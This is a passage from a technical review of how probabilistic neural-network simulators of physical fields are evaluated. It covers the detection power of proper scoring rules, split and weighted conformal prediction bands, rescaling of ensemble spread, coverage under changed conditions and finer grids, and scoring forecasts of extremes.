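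A statistically significant difference between two trained networks may not hold for the methods that produced them. Comparing the methods requires training several networks with each and including the variation between runs. Waghmare and Ziegel list several tests for comparing two forecasters and cite work that justifies comparing average scores even when conditions change over time.

### Which errors 30 test cases can reveal

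In *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023), Étienne Marcotte and colleagues systematically tested which errors the scores can detect. They built 19 pairs of a true distribution and a wrong forecast, with 16 to 4,096 variables. The error was in the distribution of individual variables in 11 pairs and in the correlations in six. In the other two, the forecast had one peak too many or too few.

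For each pair they drew an outcome, along with a sample from the truth and a sample from the wrong forecast, and recorded how much worse the wrong forecast scored. From 1,000 repetitions they calculated the power, the probability that a test on n = 30 cases detects the error when the false-alarm rate is 5%. A score that can't distinguish the wrong forecast from the truth therefore has a power of 0.05. They set the size of every error so that the NLL had a power of 0.8.

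The table gives the power of four other scores to detect some of the errors, at the best sample size and averaged over the different numbers of variables. Where an entry has two figures, they are for errors in opposite directions.

| Error | Energy score | Average CRPS | Variogram score | Dawid–Sebastiani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of one variable | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Mean of all variables | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
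| Standard deviation of one variable | 0.11, 0.28 | 0.40, 0.72 | 0.70, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.53 |
| Standard deviation of all variables | 0.61, 0.62 | 0.57, 0.52 | 0.78, 0.80 | 0.31, 0.64 |
| Skewness | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Missing correlation between all variables | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Missing correlation within separate pairs | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Missing peak | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

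The energy score detected errors in the mean about as well as the NLL. It had little power to detect missing correlation and almost none to detect skewness, as expected, since it depends mainly on bias and total variance. The Dawid–Sebastiani score did best on correlation, but the distributions in those tests were Gaussian, which favours that score. A score with a power of 0.2 at 30 cases needs about 290 cases to reach 0.8.

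These figures are for the best sample size. When there were fewer samples than variables, the power of the CRPS and the energy score fell below 0.2 even for errors in the mean. Evaluations of time-series models usually have fewer samples than variables. One standard electricity data set has 8,880 values to forecast and seven test periods, and researchers typically draw between 100 and 1,000 samples. Marcotte and colleagues recommend using more test cases, which always helps, and more samples, which helps only up to a limit.

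In a more realistic test, they fitted a forecasting model to the output of solar power plants and treated its distribution over 9,864 values as the truth. They then introduced three errors and calculated how much profit an operator would lose by using each wrong forecast to choose which plants to run and how much electricity to promise.

| Error | Lost profit | Energy score | Average CRPS | Variogram score |
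|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correlations broken | 2.3% | 1.0 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| All values multiplied by 1.05 | 3.0% | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 added to all values | 5.1% | 0.19 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

Here the energy score was best at detecting broken correlations and missed the most expensive error. The appendix gives it even less power for the added constant, 0.10. Correlations between solar plants are probably strong and extend over the whole network, and the energy score responds much more to such correlations than to short-range ones. The power of 1.0 for broken correlations is also too optimistic, because the same 100 samples served as both outcomes and forecasts. As Marcotte and colleagues acknowledge, this leaves out part of the sampling noise. On air pollution and electricity data sets, the energy score's power for broken correlations was only about 0.35.

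### Were the errors chosen to favour the NLL?

Marcotte and colleagues sized every error so that the NLL would have a power of 0.8. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, hardly any other score could do much better, so the benchmark shows how far each score falls short of a near-optimal test, not how useful it is. The tuning also makes some errors tiny. With 4,096 variables, an error in all the means shifts each by only 1.4% of a standard deviation, and the missing correlation between all variables is 0.0012. The NLL detects such errors by adding up evidence from thousands of variables, but few users would care about an error this small in any one mean or correlation.

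The comparison also computes the NLL from the exact densities of both distributions, which most learned simulators can't supply. *Scoring rule nets* (2024) leaves the NLL out of its evaluation because the result depended considerably on the method used to estimate the density from samples.

Marcotte and colleagues varied the difficulty of their tests. With 16 variables and a large enough missing correlation, every score except the average CRPS reached full power, though the energy score needed a larger error than the variogram score. They also repeated some tests with errors tuned to give the NLL a power other than 0.8, and the pattern did not change. This addresses the objection that 0.8 was arbitrary, but the errors are still scaled to the NLL. The solar test addresses that problem better because its errors are matched roughly by lost profit. There too, every score except the NLL missed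 at least one error on some data set.

The number of ensemble members may matter more than the choice of score. On the same 64 by 64 field, ignoring all correlation raises a forecast's energy score by 0.07%. With unlimited members, a paired comparison with the true distribution would detect this within a handful of fields, because the difference is nearly the same in each. With 100 members per forecast, random variation among the members obscures the difference, which takes about 500 fields to reach two standard errors. With eight members, it takes more than 6,000.

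Later work has mostly changed what the evaluator scores. For example, Lang and colleagues use neighbourhood scores, and Laajil and colleagues use projections. For the same 64 by 64 field, changing what is scored greatly reduces the amount of data needed. The forecast's 95% interval for the field average contains only 17% of outcomes, so the averages of about four of the first five test fields would fall outside it.

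## Conformal adjustment of coverage and changes in conditions

If a simulator's intervals miss too many outcomes, its users can widen them without retraining the network. Conformal prediction does this using held-out cases and guarantees nominal coverage on average, even if the errors are not Gaussian and the original intervals were poor. After this adjustment, nominal coverage is little evidence of how good the simulator is. The guarantee no longer holds when the simulator is used in conditions unlike those of the held-out cases.

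### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a simulator gives a mean μ and a spread s for the pressure in one cell. The split version of conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration cases separate from the training cases, has four steps:

1. Set aside n solved cases that played no part in training.
2. For each one, compute the scaled error |y − μ|/s.
3. Sort the scaled errors and take the one with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
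4. For a new input, state the interval μ ± qs.

With 99 calibration cases and a nominal level of 95%, the rank is (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95, so q is the 95th smallest scaled error. If q is 3.1 and the simulator predicts a mean of 10 with a spread of 0.5, the interval is 10 ± 1.55, compared with 10 ± 0.98 from the Gaussian formula.

The calibration cases and the new case together have 100 scaled errors. If the new case is no different in kind from the others, its error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, and the outcome lies inside the interval exactly when that rank is 95 or lower (ties aside). The argument doesn't depend on the accuracy of the network or the shape of its errors. A finite interval at the 95% level requires at least 19 calibration cases, since with fewer, the rank that sets the interval's limit exceeds the number of calibration cases.

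"No different in kind" means that the cases are exchangeable, which is to say that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. Successive steps of a rollout usually aren't, because errors grow over time.

The guarantee holds on average over both new cases and calibration sets. Stent and Boullé (2026), in *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators*, show how much the true coverage varies from one calibration set to another. If the cases are independent and the scaled errors have a continuous distribution, the true coverage follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, where k is the rank. With 99 calibration cases and a 95% target, its mean is 95% and its standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points. Nine in ten calibration sets give a true coverage between about 91% and 98%, and 44% of all sets give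 less than 95%. With 999 cases, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points.

Averaging over cases also doesn't solve the problem of smooth and rough porous media. If the simulator predicts the same spread for every medium, conformal prediction gives all of them an interval of roughly ±4.93, and coverage for rough media is still 90%. Calibrating the two groups separately would give each 95% coverage but leave each with half the calibration cases.

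Intervals centred on the mean work poorly for some quantities. In *PRecover 1.0*, Simm, Beucler and Hoose (2026) estimate the rates of processes inside clouds, such as the freezing of rain, from a weather model's standard output. They use conformalized quantile regression, in which a model predicts a low and a high quantile and the held-out cases determine how far to move both. In earlier work, they had found this method preferable for rates that span many orders of magnitude.

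### Bands for whole fields

A field has thousands of scaled errors, but the rank argument requires one number per field, and the choice of that number determines what the band guarantees.

| Number taken from each calibration field | Guarantee at the 95% level |
|---|---|
| Largest scaled error | All cells are inside in 95% of fields |
| 90th percentile of the scaled errors | At least 90% of cells are inside in 95% of fields |
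| None; all cells of all fields go into one pool | Roughly 95% of cells are inside, averaged over cells and fields |

Chin (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators*, uses the pooled version for heat conduction on a 32 by 32 grid, with 200 calibration fields and a nominal level of 90%. Intervals of two standard deviations covered 77% of cells for Monte Carlo dropout and 52% for five separately trained networks. Conformal rescaling raised the dropout coverage to 89%. Chin treats the pooled cells as exchangeable and concludes that the guarantee holds at every location. But cells of the same field resemble one another more than cells of different fields do, and a single pooled threshold can cover easy locations too often and hard ones too rarely. The reported widths are also inconsistent, because the rescaled dropout intervals are narrower on average than the original ones (0.019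 against 0.021) yet cover more cells, which is impossible if every interval is multiplied by the same factor.

*Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification for Operator Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Ma, Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar, 2024) introduced an influential early method that guarantees coverage for a chosen share of the points in each field. It trains a second neural operator to predict the size of the first one's error at each point, then rescales that prediction on held-out fields to form an uncertainty band. The target was for at least 98% of test fields to have a set share of their points inside the band. That share was 98% for the porous medium and 96% for the pressure on a car's surface.

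| Method | Porous medium: fields that pass | Average radius | Car: fields that pass | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error network, rescaled | 98.6% | 0.00062 | 98.2% | 0.55 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4% | 0.00069 | 18.9% | 0.12 |
| Laplace approximation | 100% | 0.035 | 94.6% | 1.95 |

The radii for dropout and Laplace stayed the same when Ma and colleagues relaxed the required share of points, so they apparently did not rescale those two methods. The car comparison therefore shows the benefit of rescaling more than the quality of the error network.

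Stent and Boullé remove a source of excess width from this method. The original corrects for checking only finitely many points, and this correction assumes that the points are independent random draws. It is unnecessary on a regular grid, where one can directly guarantee the share of cells inside the band. They compared the two rules using the same trained networks, with a target of 90% of fields having at least 90% of their cells inside the band. For the porous medium, the older rule's bands were 2.37 times as wide as the new rule's on a 12 by 12 grid and 1.16 times as wide on an 84 by 84 grid. On a 60 by 60 grid, about 98% of fields passed under the older rule, while the new rule's results closely followed the predicted distribution around 90%.

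### What nominal coverage still shows

In *Operator learning for the 2D incompressible Navier-Stokes equations*, Wang, Gang and Deng (2026) applied the strictest of these guarantees to five simulators. Each simulator predicted ten future frames of a turbulent flow's vorticity (local rotation) on a 64 by 64 grid, and a forecast counted as covered only if all 40,960 values were inside the band. The simulators were trained on 800 cases, and the other 400 were split at random into calibration and test sets 1,000 times.

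| Source of the spread | Coverage at the 96% level | Average half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a network trained on noisy data | 96.01% | 3.79 |
| None (same width everywhere) | 96.04% | 4.19 |
| Laplace approximation | 95.97% | 4.40 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 95.95% | 8.53 |
| Error network | 96.13% | 16.78 |

All five bands have practically the same coverage, although the widest is more than four times as wide as the narrowest. Three of the four methods for predicting where the errors would be large produced wider bands than the method that made no such prediction. The error network was at a disadvantage because it shared the 800 training cases with the network that made the predictions.

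The narrowest band comes from the paper's own method, which trains a second network on data with a little added noise and uses the difference between the two networks' predictions as the spread, averaged over windows of 15 by 15 cells. Without that averaging, the half-width rose from 3.79 to 84. Also removing a lower limit on the spread raised it to about 200,000, while coverage stayed near 96%. The band widens this much because the largest scaled error in the field sets its width, so one cell with a spread near zero widens it everywhere. The paper describes the averaging only for its own method, so isolated cells like this may account for part of dropout's poor result. The method's advantage over a constant width is modest. Retraining the second network at the same noise level changed the half-width from 3.79 to 3.41, about as much as the gap between the two methods.

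Once intervals have been adjusted to reach a nominal level, measured coverage at that level is mainly a check on the procedure. A clear shortfall on new cases indicates a mistake or a change in conditions. Comparing simulators requires interval width, the interval score (width plus a penalty for misses) and coverage within groups of similar inputs. Coverage at unadjusted levels is also informative, because a scaling factor chosen at 95% can leave the 50% intervals too wide.

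Proper scores may change little after recalibration. Wibbeke and colleagues applied four recalibration methods to deep ensembles on 16 real data sets. The NLL, the CRPS and the interval score often changed by less than 3%, while measures based on coverage changed more, sometimes for the worse. For nearly every data set and method, at least one measure improved and another worsened. The scores should change little when the original spread was nearly right, because an expected proper score is flat near its minimum. If a Gaussian forecast's standard deviation is 10% too small, its NLL rises by only 0.012, but the coverage of its 95% intervals falls to 92%.

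### Multiplying the spread by one factor

A conformal band has no density or ensemble members, so NLL and the energy score can't be computed for it. To apply the adjustment to the forecast itself, one can rescale the ensemble about its mean m, replacing each member x with m + r(x − m). Setting r = q/1.96 brings 95% Gaussian intervals to their nominal coverage.

The other measures are generally lowest at different values of the factor r. The pointwise Gaussian NLL is lowest when r² equals A, the average squared scaled error, and this choice lowers it by (A − 1 − log A)/2. The energy score of a large field is lowest when r makes the total spread equal the total error, regardless of where in the field each occurs.

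The three factors agree if a Gaussian forecast is wrong only in its overall scale. They differ widely for the earlier forecast with misplaced spread, whose variance is 0.1 in half of the 4,096 cells and 1.9 in the rest. The table shows the effect of choosing r by each measure. Each score is given as the increase over the score of the true distribution, whose 95% intervals have a half-width of 1.96.

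| Measure used to choose r | r | Energy score | NLL per cell | Coverage | Average half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 1.00 | 0.0025% | 1.72 | 73% | 1.66 |
| NLL | 2.29 | 25% | 0.42 | 92% | 3.81 |
| Coverage | 2.65 | 36% | 0.43 | 95% | 4.41 |

Correcting the coverage makes the energy score a third worse. It also doesn't fix the basic fault, because coverage is now 90% in half the cells and almost 100% in the other half, and the intervals are more than twice as wide as necessary. A similar conflict may explain why the variance correction for simulated water greatly improved the NLL but slightly worsened the energy score.

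Rescaling can't restore missing correlation either, because multiplying every deviation by r leaves all correlations unchanged. For the earlier 64 by 64 field whose forecast ignores correlation, a factor of nine would correct the interval for the field average but make every cell's interval nine times too wide. A conformal band based on the largest scaled error would still contain the whole field at the stated rate, because real errors determine its width, but sums and averages computed from the forecast's samples would remain wrong.

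Calibration-aware training is more flexible because it can fit several noise levels inside the network, but it has no conformal guarantee. *Direct Learning of Calibration-Aware Uncertainty for Neural PDE Surrogates* reports that the learned uncertainty grew when the network was given less of the field and shrank with more training data. When the network was given the whole field, the calibration error was almost the same on test data as on the held-out data used for fitting, so the remaining error probably doesn't come from having too few held-out cases.

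### New parameters

Suppose new conditions multiply a simulator's errors by some factor while its stated spread stays the same. The table gives the results for a Gaussian forecast whose standard deviation of 1 was correct before the change.

| Growth in errors | Coverage of 95% intervals | NLL | NLL if the spread had grown too | CRPS | CRPS if the spread had grown too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
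| 1.5 times | 81% | 2.04 | 1.82 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 2 times | 67% | 2.92 | 2.11 | 1.22 | 1.13 |
| 3 times | 49% | 5.42 | 2.52 | 1.96 | 1.69 |

If errors triple under new conditions while the predicted spread stays the same, the CRPS more than triples. Most of that increase reflects lost accuracy and would have occurred even if the spread had grown to match the errors, so a rise in the CRPS is poor evidence of overconfidence. Most of the rise in the NLL, however, occurs because the spread did not grow.

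Lorenzon and Regazzoni's overconfident forecast for the Ginzburg–Landau field whose parameter was larger than any in training is a real example.

If the new conditions are a different mixture of familiar cases, weighting the calibration cases can restore the coverage guarantee. Each case's weight is proportional to its input's frequency in the new conditions divided by its frequency in the calibration set. If half the calibration media are rough but 80% of the media in use are, the unweighted interval of ±4.93 covers 92% of outcomes. Giving rough cases a weight of 1.6 and smooth ones 0.4 widens the interval to about ±5.59 and restores 95% coverage. Weighting can't help with media rougher than any in the calibration set, because the set contains no errors from such media.

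### Later times and finer grids

Treating each whole rollout as a single case keeps exchangeability if the calibration rollouts are as long as the rollouts in use. The coverage guarantee fails for times beyond those in the calibration set. Stiller, Schneider and Hüllermeier (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Time-Dependent PDEs*, tested this with neural operators on linear equations whose solutions become more unstable over time, aiming to cover the whole field in 90% of cases. Ordinary conformal bands kept their coverage for some parameter settings, but small changes in the parameters made it fall below the target at later steps. This undercoverage does not appear with equations that smooth the field, because errors then shrink with time and earlier bands become too wide.

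Their remedy is to weight the calibration cases. For a linear equation with Gaussian starting states, the state remains Gaussian, so a formula gives the weights. In their comparison, only this method consistently met the coverage target, both on simulations and on measurements of heated metal, lake temperature and diffusing dye. But when a test case is too unlike the calibration cases, its band becomes infinite, which is safe but not useful. The guarantee also doesn't extend to nonlinear equations, which include most flows of practical interest.

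Adaptive conformal methods widen the prediction bands after an outcome falls outside them and narrow them after one falls inside. They need the true outcome soon after each forecast. Weather services get it, but an engineer who has replaced a solver with a learned simulator usually doesn't. The methods guarantee coverage only on average over time, so coverage at a particular step can be far below the target.

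Refining the grid weakens the guarantee in a less obvious way. A known bound limits the loss of coverage by the total variation distance between the data before and after swapping a calibration case with the test case. This distance is the largest difference in the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For p independent cells with standard deviation 1, all of which drift by δ between calibration and use, Stiller and colleagues derive a distance of

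2Φ(δ√(p/2)) − 1.

With a drift of 0.05, the distance is 0.03 for one cell, 0.28 for 100 cells and 0.98 for 4,096 cells, where the bound guarantees nothing. For smooth fields with a smooth drift, neighbouring cells carry much the same information, so the distance levels off below 1 as the grid gets finer. They recommend calibrating only the part of the field that matters, such as a few depths in a lake.

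Coverage may hold even when the guarantee no longer applies, since a network that predicts the drift correctly may make the same errors as before. But coverage can fall severely when a neural operator is calibrated on one grid and evaluated on a finer one. Stent and Boullé calibrated bands for the porous medium on grids from 12 by 12 to 84 by 84 cells and evaluated them at 420 by 420. When they ran the networks directly on the fine grid, no test field had at least 90% of its cells inside the band, whichever grid they had calibrated on. Interpolating the coarse predictions worked only from the 84 by 84 grid; from grids of 42 by 42 or coarser, coverage was close to zero. *Distribution-Free Robust Predict-Then-Optimize in Function Spaces* (2026) extends conformal guarantees from fixed grids to whole functions, under assumptions about their smoothness.

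### Scoring forecasts of extremes

A 95% coverage guarantee offers little protection against extremes, because the 5% of permitted misses can include all of them. But testing a simulator only on cases where an extreme occurred rewards exaggeration. Selecting cases by their outcome changes the distribution of outcomes in the test set, so a forecaster who always predicts an extreme gets the best score, even under a proper scoring rule.

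Suppose the outcome is standard Gaussian and values above 2, which occur in 2.3% of cases, count as extreme. One forecaster always states the true distribution, N(0, 1). Another always states N(2.5, 1), which assigns a 69% probability to extreme values.

| Score | True distribution | Exaggerated forecast |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS, all cases | 0.56 | 1.98 |
| CRPS, only cases with outcomes above 2 | 1.82 | 0.28 |
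| Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases | 0.008 | 0.30 |
| Censored NLL, all cases | 0.11 | 1.17 |

On the selected cases, the exaggerated forecast appears more than six times as good. The selection removes all its false alarms.

The threshold-weighted CRPS keeps every case but counts only the part of the forecast that concerns extremes:

∫ w(t)(F(t) − H(t))² dt,

where F and H are the same functions as in the ordinary CRPS. Here the weight w(t) is 1 for thresholds of at least 2 and 0 below. If no extreme occurs, a forecast that gave extremes a high probability still pays for it. The score is proper for any weight that is never negative and does not depend on the outcome. It is not strictly proper with this weight, because it ignores how the forecast divides its probability among values below 2.

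One computes the score from an ensemble by replacing every value below 2 with 2, in both the members and the outcome, and then calculating the ordinary CRPS. The censored NLL uses the forecast density for outcomes above 2 and the total forecast probability of staying below 2 for all other outcomes.

For fields, one can clip each cell in the same way and compute the energy score, which stays proper but still responds weakly to misplaced spread. If the highest pressure anywhere in the field matters most, it is better to take the maximum of each ensemble member and of the outcome, then apply the threshold-weighted CRPS to these maxima. Extremes remain scarce whichever score is used, and only about five of 200 independent test cases would exceed the threshold in the example.
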